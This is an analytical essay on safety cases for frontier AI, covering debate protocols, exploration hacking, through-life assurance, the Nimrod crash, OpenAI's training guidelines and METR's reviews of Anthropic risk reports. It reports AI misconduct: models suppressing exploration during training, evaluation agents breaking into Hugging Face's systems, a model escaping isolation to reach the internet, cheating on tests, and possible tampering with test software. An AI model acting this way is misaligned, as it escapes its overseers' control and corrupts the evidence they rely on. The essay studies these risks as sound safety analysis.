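Critics have asked whether anyone can write a convincing case of this kind yet. In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, Teixeira and colleagues argue that progress is "bottlenecked by the absence of a mature basic science". They compare AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator requires the designer of a new reactor to show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The regulator also publishes a guide to acceptable methods, assumptions and approximations, which engineers can follow because they understand the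 physics. Teixeira and colleagues liken a safety case for advanced AI to estimating a reactor's risk without any knowledge of nuclear physics, and they call robust cases for such systems "hypothetical objects".

Many people in the field would agree that safety cases depend on unfinished research. Buhl and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper on safety cases that those for future systems would probably need "significant research breakthroughs". The experts consulted for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* named basic science among the largest gaps. According to the post's summary of their views, comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years.

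In 2024, AISI acknowledged that a full safety case for much more advanced models was not yet possible, and that anyone writing one would have to assume the results of future experiments or the existence of new methods. It planned to sketch cases anyway because it thought a detailed sketch would be easier to check for holes than a high-level argument, and would show where more research was needed. It also hoped that sketches would help researchers who disagree strongly about the risks to pinpoint their disagreements. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team applies this idea by splitting a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time, using proofs for some and experiments for others. The debate sketch became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

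AISI's rationale is a good reason to write sketches, but it doesn't answer the criticism that they provide no assurance. Teixeira and colleagues don't really oppose that rationale, since they want future safety cases to guide basic research. They and AISI disagree mainly about emphasis. AISI starts from particular safety methods and asks what evidence they lack, while Teixeira and colleagues want more work on foundations, which might support different methods.

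AISI's list of missing results is useful only if developers later build something like the system in the sketch. If they train future systems in another way, researchers may have spent years proving theorems about the wrong protocol. AISI expects many of the lessons to transfer, but Grosse writes that probably none of his own three sketches will hold up in detail against future evidence.

### What happened to the missing premises

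The debate sketch relied on a forthcoming protocol, which appeared in June 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues. The paper addresses a trick called an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims about the ranges must be false. To find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

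In the new protocol, the opponent assigns a probability to each claim and no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater has to show where a probability is wrong. The opponent can give each range a 1% chance of containing a factor, and a dishonest debater who also doesn't know the factor can't do any better.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, near equilibrium, the system answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The debaters must know the answers to the smaller claims, and the argument must be stable, meaning that a small error in those answers changes the conclusion by at most ρ times as much. The debaters must also be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoffs, where d is the number of levels in the debate. In one of the paper's examples, ρ is 4. With five levels and ε = 1%, the limit is:

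0.01 / 4⁶ ≈ 0.0000024

To guarantee 95% correct answers, a developer would therefore have to train the debaters to within about two millionths of their best payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The knowledge and stability conditions would also have to hold on all but about two questions in a million. A real system might do well without meeting these conditions, but the developer would then need evidence other than the proof.

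The proof still raises two premises from missing to partly supported: that debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium, and that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. It gives less support to the blank premise about small errors, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability without showing that real questions have it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

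An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected result.

Training may never find a winning honest strategy, even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This weakens support for the premise that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time, at least as a general rule.

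Lechner and colleagues also show that, on some problems, a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the learner could be wrong in about 20% of rounds, ignoring a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, the share of mistakes would eventually fall to about 1%. The result means that a small amount of systematic error may matter more than Buhl and colleagues' sketch suggests. It doesn't refute their expectation that random errors by judges would "wash out" during training, because it allows the wrong verdicts to fall in the worst possible places.

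Experiments give some support to the premise about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. About half of the participants began with a false belief about it. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still far from a dependable training signal.

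The sketch uses an AI system to simulate the human judge, and the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. A developer therefore can't assume that an off-the-shelf model will respond to debate as people do. These models weren't trained to imitate the human participants, though, so an accurate simulation may still be possible.

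*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested "a narrower prerequisite" of the debate sketch, namely whether debate helps a weaker AI judge tell right answers from wrong ones. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because a developer who rewards wrong answers teaches the model to give them. Later rounds of argument added no measurable improvement, so the experiment supports using a critic more than it supports long, branching debates. The experiment also did not involve training the debaters.

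Carro and colleagues report the results of two studies that trained models with debate. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), debate training led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. In Wells and colleagues (2026), it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Debate training can therefore help, but the premise that it rewards only correct answers remains in doubt.

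Exploration hacking, the largest gap in the debate sketch, looks more serious than it did in 2025. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, conclude that it is "a possible failure mode" for sufficiently capable models, and found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. This is progress on the list of research Buhl and colleagues asked for, even though it lowers support for the premise that the model explores honestly.

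A developer might catch such a model by reading its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Neither sketch uses written reasoning as its main evidence. But Grosse's precautions include reading transcripts of failed tests to see whether the model was really trying, and that check becomes weaker if the reasoning is harder to follow. The change also removes some of the evidence against exploration hacking that is easiest to gather, so developers have more need of methods that look inside the model, though those methods are no more likely to work than before.

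Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that several recent breakthroughs have convinced him that interpretability research is on the right track and has a real chance of success. He adds that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly. His optimism is some reason to think that researchers will eventually supply the missing evidence, but it doesn't support the premises that alarming features stay inactive in harmless use and keep their meaning over a long conversation.

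### Plausible premises that nobody has demonstrated

If researchers solved exploration hacking and reduced the debate sketch to ten plausible but undemonstrated premises, some of these might already be true of the system, such as the premise that human judges make few systematic errors. P(R) would then no longer be zero, and a decision-maker could reasonably ask whether the sketch deserves a little weight.

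An argument that depends on unfinished research would carry too little weight to matter in a decision to release a dangerous system. If it had ten premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 11% if they were independent, and at most 80% however they were related. Even 80% is far below the confidence needed to rule out a catastrophe. The 80% estimates would also need a basis, such as expert opinion or early experiments. Arranging the premises in a diagram can reveal that a popular belief depends on a hunch, but it adds no evidence for any of them.

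A company could reasonably rely more on the sketch for decisions where an error in it would do little harm. Suppose the company already has good grounds to run a research agent because the agent can't leave an isolated datacentre or do serious damage through its reports, and it must choose between debate training and ordinary human feedback. A plausible argument for debate is then a good reason to try it, provided the company doesn't relax the isolation as a result.

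Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. This helps only if the arguments don't fail together, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many safety techniques share failure modes.

The debate and interpretability sketches appear to share at least one unsolved problem, which is finding a capable model that developers can trust. The debate sketch needs a simulated judge that won't deceive the developers, and the interpretability sketch needs a trustworthy model to label the features. If every model capable enough for these jobs is also capable enough to deceive, both arguments fail. A developer that wanted to combine the two arguments would first have to show that it has a suitable model it can trust, or find a way to do both jobs without one.

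## Assurance at release and assurance throughout development

In the debate sketch, the evidence for safety begins with how developers train the system. Most of the other sketches start with a finished model, and their argument is that it is safe to release because tests found no problem. Feakins and colleagues write that this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Aircraft makers do run tests, for example to find out what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but testing is only one of many steps.

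Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt through-life assurance, which covers design, development, release, operation and retirement. It would begin before training. Managers might consider whether to build a model that performs better but reasons in a form people can't follow, and developers might change the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons. The company would record these decisions and later tests in the safety case, and keep it up to date until it retired the model.

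Feakins and colleagues' main example of the narrower approach is the March 2024 framework, in which Clymer and colleagues "specifically focus on deployment decisions" over a set "deployment window". Clymer and colleagues mention that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues argue that the focus on deployment separates stages of a model's life that affect one another.

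The criticism fits inability arguments well, because DeepMind's case and the cyber template contain little or no evidence about how the developer designed and trained the model. The criticism fits the debate sketch badly, though Feakins and colleagues don't cite that sketch as an example. Anthropic's sketches also depend on the developer never training the model against a measurement that the safety case will need.

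The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because engineers understand an aircraft's design much better than AI developers understand what a model has learned. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests, but a failed test proves little, so they have reason to collect other evidence as well.

### The eight steps of safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional process in eight steps, using an aircraft autopilot as an example. They apply these steps to AI companies' frameworks and one research programme, but not to the sketches. The last column of the table applies the steps to the sketches.

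| Step | For an autopilot | In typical sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the people involved | Partly: the debate sketch describes an isolated datacentre, but DeepMind's case has only "internal deployment" |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the aircraft's altitude within a set range | Rarely: a general-purpose model has no single task |
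| 3. Analyse the hazards | Find out what could make the aircraft pitch down without a command | Partly: most start from one type of harm chosen in advance |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Acceptable failure rates, and no single fault that can cause a catastrophe | Rarely: most have no limit on risk |
| 5. Validate the safety requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures create | Rarely: the cyber template marks its claims of completeness as unsupported |
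| 6. Specify how the system works | The design that engineers will build | Partly for safeguards, rarely for the model |
| 7. Verify the system | Code reviews, automated analysis and tests | Yes: most of the evidence belongs here |
| 8. Write the assurance case | An argument that the first seven steps were enough | Yes, in outline |

The sketches are strongest on verification, but Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes together with mistakes in earlier steps. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic MCAS system relied on a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. An AI developer could similarly run every planned test correctly and still miss a route to harm that nobody had listed.

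Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. They find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme that aims to give quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. The safety case sketches include at least an attempt at step 8.

They also accept that the process is hard to apply to AI. A developer who doesn't understand how a learned system works will struggle with steps 6 and 7. Steps 1 to 5 depend on how people use the system, so they mostly fall to whoever builds a particular application. Aviation has a similar division. The US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own. The division of work is a poor excuse for DeepMind, though, because its safety case covers use inside the company. DeepMind builds the model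 and decides what its staff may use it for, so it could carry out the first five steps itself.

### Product, process and organisational assurance

Safety evidence can be about a product, the process that produced it, or the organisation responsible for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure on the Cover Your Tracks task is product evidence. A record of who chose that task and whether they had a stake in the release would be process evidence. Organisational evidence might show that an evaluator who reported a dangerous score could delay the release, and that managers had acted on such warnings before.

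DeepMind's published case consists almost entirely of product evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues, in one of its three counter-cases, that product evidence alone cannot justify a high-stakes release. Other findings support this. The reviewers rate the system's criticality as high and doubt that black-box testing can establish the very low failure rates such systems usually need. In conventional systems, they write, preventing severe harm would take specialised development practices and several layers of defence. They would expect the developer to have assessed the risks, set targets for reducing them, looked for possible faults and estimated how often the remaining ones would cause failures. DeepMind may have done this work, but it published none of it with the case.

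Process evidence affects how far anyone should trust the tests, even though DeepMind could rightly reply that a model without a dangerous ability is harmless however carelessly the company built it. A low score means much less if the evaluators chose easy tasks or made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Tests of Gemini also couldn't establish DeepMind's premise about human oversight, because that premise is a claim about the organisation.

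The reviewers describe another type of risk, which they call a precursor pathway. A model now in use weakens the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model does no severe harm itself, so a safety case about that model alone could be correct and still miss the danger. To catch it, the company would have to keep checking whether its oversight was still as good as when it wrote the case.

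However, process evidence deserves less weight in AI than in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the long experience and large amount of data behind the aviation process. AI developers have no comparable record showing which training practices lead to safe models, so a company could follow all its procedures and still produce a dangerous model.

### How far earlier papers covered development

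Some of the literature before the York paper covered development as well as release. Buhl and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they defined development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper briefly discusses through-life steps. They say that *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton and three co-authors at AISI, also includes steps for developers to take during development but leaves them "relatively unexplored".

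Feakins and colleagues have two more specific objections to Hilton and colleagues' paper. First, the paper implies that arguments about an organisation and its training culture are relevant only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think such arguments may matter more for highly capable systems, because people understand them less well. This seems right, because as models get better at recognising or gaming tests, a decision-maker has to depend more on the judgement and honesty of the people running them.

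Feakins and colleagues' second objection is to a separate "pretraining safety case", covering the first and largest stage of training. They think this would divide an assessment that ought to consider the system as a whole. But a company has to decide whether to start training before there is a model to test, so it needs an argument it can make at that point. Dividing the case by stage does damage only if the company ignores the assumptions in the earlier documents when it writes the later ones.

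*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to keep a safety case up to date after its first version. It proposes a partly automated system, based on methods from self-driving vehicles, that links claims in the safety case to measurements and shows when a claim needs revision. In the cyber template, for example, a developer might take the claim that the model gives non-experts no serious help and link it to the model's scores on new tasks and to reports of misuse. If either rose past a set level, the developer would have to reconsider the claim.

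The idea of dynamic safety cases is older than frontier AI. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York authors, had already co-written a proposal for them with Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai. The York authors' list of safety case research, which is only illustrative, omits the 2024 paper. That paper weakens the complaint that the AI literature neglects the later stages of a system's life. It does less to answer the complaint about the earlier stages, because a developer has to know what to measure before it can use measurements to spot a problem.

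### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. Even a rigorous safety case for releasing that model would not have covered the evaluation.

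OpenAI's rules also concentrated on release. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also had to reduce the risks during development, but only if a model reached the next level, "Critical". The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied the company's processes for severe risks to models it had deployed externally and "in some cases internally".

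The incident exposes a problem for inability arguments in particular. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators have to try hard to elicit it. The better they do this, the more dangerous the test becomes if the model does have the ability. Most of the sketches treat tests as a source of evidence and do not consider that the tests themselves could be hazardous.

The York authors could reasonably cite the incident in support of assurance before release, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a single case covering a model's whole life. A hazard analysis of the evaluation alone might have found the weakness, and a through-life case could have contained the same mistaken assumption that the test environment was secure.

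A second incident occurred during training. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家, a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September despite controls meant to isolate it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

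Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, gives a detailed account of the guidelines. The safety case has to cover how training affects the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during training. It then goes through several checks:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
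- Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this affects their performance review.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts a plan to pause all the training runs it affects.

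Under a similar rule for monitoring, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

The guidelines cover more of what the York paper calls for than most of the sketches do. Measurements of the model's behaviour are product evidence, the dissent report concerns the process, and the vetoes and performance reviews concern the organisation. The responsible leader is also similar to the named risk owner that safety engineers expect.

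But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. On a literal reading, OpenAI could comply with them without writing a safety case for an evaluation like the one in July. The guidelines would still help with such an evaluation indirectly, because they call for stronger isolation of the research systems and for "a safety analysis" before the company uses models in training to look for gaps in that isolation.

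The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks that may be incomplete. He would also count harmful attempts as incidents when the model fails or gives up for strategic reasons. That would suit a safety case well, since a failed attempt shows that the model can't be trusted even though the containment worked.

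On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI contains the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After external release, it must also protect against large-scale misuse.

The safeguards change between stages because the model gains access to more. IT之家 reports that OpenAI no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. The company says it can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It has concluded from the July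 incident that isolation alone can't control highly capable models.

OpenAI has published the rules for its safety cases and a description of the stages, but it does not appear to have published a completed case for a named training run, any dissent reports, or a record of how often leaders have used their vetoes. Outside assessors can examine some internal material under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Everyone else has to trust the company that it follows the procedures and that the evidence is good enough.

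One commitment in the September guidelines is easier to check. OpenAI should publish what it finds when it investigates serious incidents, say what it will change, and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. A company in Hugging Face's position could compare such a report with its own records. But this would test the safety case only after it had failed, and there would be no report if the case had succeeded through luck.

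### The York authors' own argument

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN argument whose top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below this are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for controlling each event covers development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence for each goal.

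The structure meets their main demand because a single argument covers both decisions about training data and monitoring after release. It has no explicit stage for retirement, although they write that a safety case should last until the system is retired. They also describe the two events as examples from a larger set of possible hazards, so controlling both would not be enough to establish the top-level goal.

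The evidence is much weaker than the structure. Feakins and colleagues write that a safety case should bring together evidence about risk from throughout a system's development, and that evidence in GSN means references to data or results. Their example has no particular system, and parts of it remain to be filled in. They draw its evidence from twelve existing publications, at least four of which are posts on company or community websites. One is a 2022 post by Evan Hubinger entitled *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

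Some of these sources may only supply definitions. Others report experiments, such as Anthropic's work on filtering dangerous information out of training data. A result like that is a good reason to try the method, but it isn't evidence that the method worked on a different model. A developer would have to filter its own data, test its own model and replace the citation with its own results.

The debate sketch is another of the twelve. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong argument based on debate is possible yet, so their sketch can't provide much support for anyone else's argument. In this respect, the York example depends on unfinished research, as the sketches do.

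By its authors' standards, the example shows how to arrange a safety case but lacks the evidence to complete one. They say they want to build on it in later work.

Habli and several other York researchers offer a fuller alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced (between safety and other ethical concerns), integrated (across technical and social questions) and grounded (in established safety practice). The top-level argument is about whether using the system is ethically acceptable. It depends on an argument that the whole system is safe in its setting, which depends on an argument about the AI model inside it.

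For a model with a specific purpose, the BIG argument uses an existing York method called AMLAS, which follows the model's development. The developer derives safety requirements for the model from those of the whole system, then justifies the choice of training data, the training, the tests and the way the model fits into the system. This process covers most of the steps that the sketches rarely include. For example, if a model has to recognise pedestrians, the developer can work out how often it can be allowed to miss one and check whether the data includes pedestrians at night.

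A general-purpose model has no such task from which to derive requirements. The BIG argument therefore treats these models separately, with particular attention to dangerous behaviour that emerges from their capabilities. It gives a better account than the sketches of where evidence belongs in a safety case, but it faces the same difficulties, because developers still have to find out what the model can do and predict how it will behave in untested settings.

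## Author bias and outside review

A developer that writes its own safety case decides which evidence goes into it. People assigned to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and stop once they have enough, a habit called confirmation bias. The best-known example of harm from a biased safety case involves a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, and later summarised its findings in a speech to nuclear engineers.

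*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod's manufacturers took four years to write the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off at a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed a Nimrod. The manufacturers had not dealt with the missing fire suppression, even though fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

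Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", a large amount of documentation that reassures people without making anything safer. He found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Their authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and tended to give customers the answers they wanted. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the right process, not whether the argument was any good. He also warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal is the conclusion the author hopes to reach.

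Besides bias, Haddon-Cave lists budget cuts, reorganisation, an ageing fleet and decades of fuel leaks that people had come to accept as normal as causes of the Nimrod accident. AI developers have mostly written their own safety cases, so his complaint about outside contractors doesn't apply to them. But they have a stronger commercial interest in a favourable conclusion than a contractor that is paid either way. DeepMind's case, with its list of unresolved doubts, has a mild form of the Nimrod fault. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly.

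### How much a finished safety case proves

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases, which she argues invite confirmation bias. To counter this bias, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* follows her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, in recommending that reviewers start by trying to show that the system is not safe to deploy and do their best to break the argument.

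A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reviewer's attitude matters. Suppose half of a developer's systems are safe, and it could write a convincing safety case for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose a hostile reviewer finds a serious fault in 70% of the convincing cases for unsafe systems and wrongly objects to 20% of those for safe systems. If this reviewer raises no objection to a convincing case, the probability that the system is safe rises to 76%.

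- Safe systems whose case survives: 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%
- Unsafe systems whose case survives: 0.80 × 0.3 = 24%
- Probability that a system is safe if its case survives: 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.24) = 76%

A friendly reviewer who passed nearly everything would leave the figure close to 54%. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence of such reviews from an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

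### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks author bias starts before any review. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he writes that trying to write a safety case has "bad epistemic effects on researchers" because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He expects these effects to be worse at AI companies, which very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case and would want the document to make them look good.

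He would rather see companies publish risk reports. Each report would compile the evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It would give the strongest arguments on both sides and would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and its redactions, and ideally would write it.

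Greenblatt responds at length to the objection that risk reports would make it too easy for companies to continue when evidence is sparse, as it probably will be, since companies can avoid looking for bad news. A company that must make a safety case but has little evidence has failed to show safety, which sounds like a reason to pause. In a risk report, the same lack of evidence means that nobody has found a compelling danger, which sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but predicts that companies would respond to such a requirement by writing bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws wouldn't stop them. He would still let a developer include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

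Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing safety cases done badly, since a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development. They see his objection as safety engineering's old complaint about "paper safety". They slightly overstate his position, since he doesn't consider safety cases useless.

The reply to Greenblatt is right about what a good safety case contains, but it doesn't answer his point about incentives. The Nimrod safety case came from an industry that already had the practices the reply recommends, and it still missed an obvious fire risk. Greenblatt admits that a risk report doesn't remove the incentives either. A reader of his post doubted that a new name would make researchers write more about extreme dangers.

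### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's experience partly tests that doubt, because the company built its 2026 safety policy around risk reports. An important difference from Greenblatt's proposal is that Anthropic argues for a conclusion in its reports. In its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It supports this with four general claims about the model and an analysis of eight routes to catastrophe, so the report works much like a safety case.

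In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published separate reviews of two drafts of that report. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later draft, rates 15 claims. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of them, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

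METR had two main objections:

- *The tests of the model's goals may be too weak.* Many were artificial scenarios that the model could recognise as tests, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in minor ways, such as cheating, that the company's assessment had missed.
- *Anthropic gave little evidence of what the model can't do.* Its main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of its own staff. METR wanted predictions about long tasks that a test could prove wrong.

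METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is only available after release, so a review that depends on it can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

The review also shows that outsiders can learn a lot by asking questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's ratings. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on secretly completing harmful side tasks had methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. Someone who read only the report would not have learned either fact. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. METR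 had to rely on Anthropic to answer honestly.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

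A company can lean towards reassuring conclusions in a risk report as well as in a safety case, and here the outside review exposed the weak reasoning. Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee an outside review of every report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of that report but had not.

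METR has also tried something closer to what Greenblatt wants. METR itself wrote the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the use of AI inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations.

### Defeaters, counter-cases and risk cases

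Safety engineers have proposed several ways to make authors or reviewers look for evidence against a safety case. The table includes two versions of the risk case because people use the term for two different documents.

| Remedy | What it contains | Relation to the safety case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeaters | Specific doubts about single claims or steps | Part of it | An author can list doubts without resolving them |
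| Counter-case | An argument that the safety case fails | A reviewer writes it in response | It takes time and access to information |
| Risk case (Haddon-Cave) | An account of how the operator manages the risks | Replaces it | The author may be just as biased |
| Risk case (Clymer and colleagues) | An argument that the system is dangerous | Reviewers read the two together | If it fails, people may take that as proof of safety |

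A counter-case can show how several tolerable doubts add up to a serious one. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had separate doubts about deliberate underperformance, the narrow range of tasks and the unclear boundaries of the system. Their first counter-case combined these into one argument that DeepMind wasn't justified in relying on its tests. Writing counter-cases also led them to new doubts, such as whether a model working inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that runs the tests.

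The reviewers recommend counter-cases, but Feakins and colleagues appear to disagree with them about this kind of document. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that people review risk cases alongside safety cases, saying that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

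The disagreement is mostly about a word. The proposed replacement for safety cases was Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases", a new name meant to remind people that they are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". The ministry could reject that change for many reasons unrelated to whether a second document, arguing the other side, would help reviewers. Clymer and colleagues suggested a second document, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three. Feakins and colleagues' objection is fair as a point about terminology, but it is not a reason to avoid counter-cases.

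The idea behind Haddon-Cave's new name came partly from York researchers. He credits John McDermid and Tim Kelly with the advice to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". A company could easily include the evidence of risk in its own safety case, as Feakins and colleagues want, and have somebody else challenge the result, as the reviewers want.

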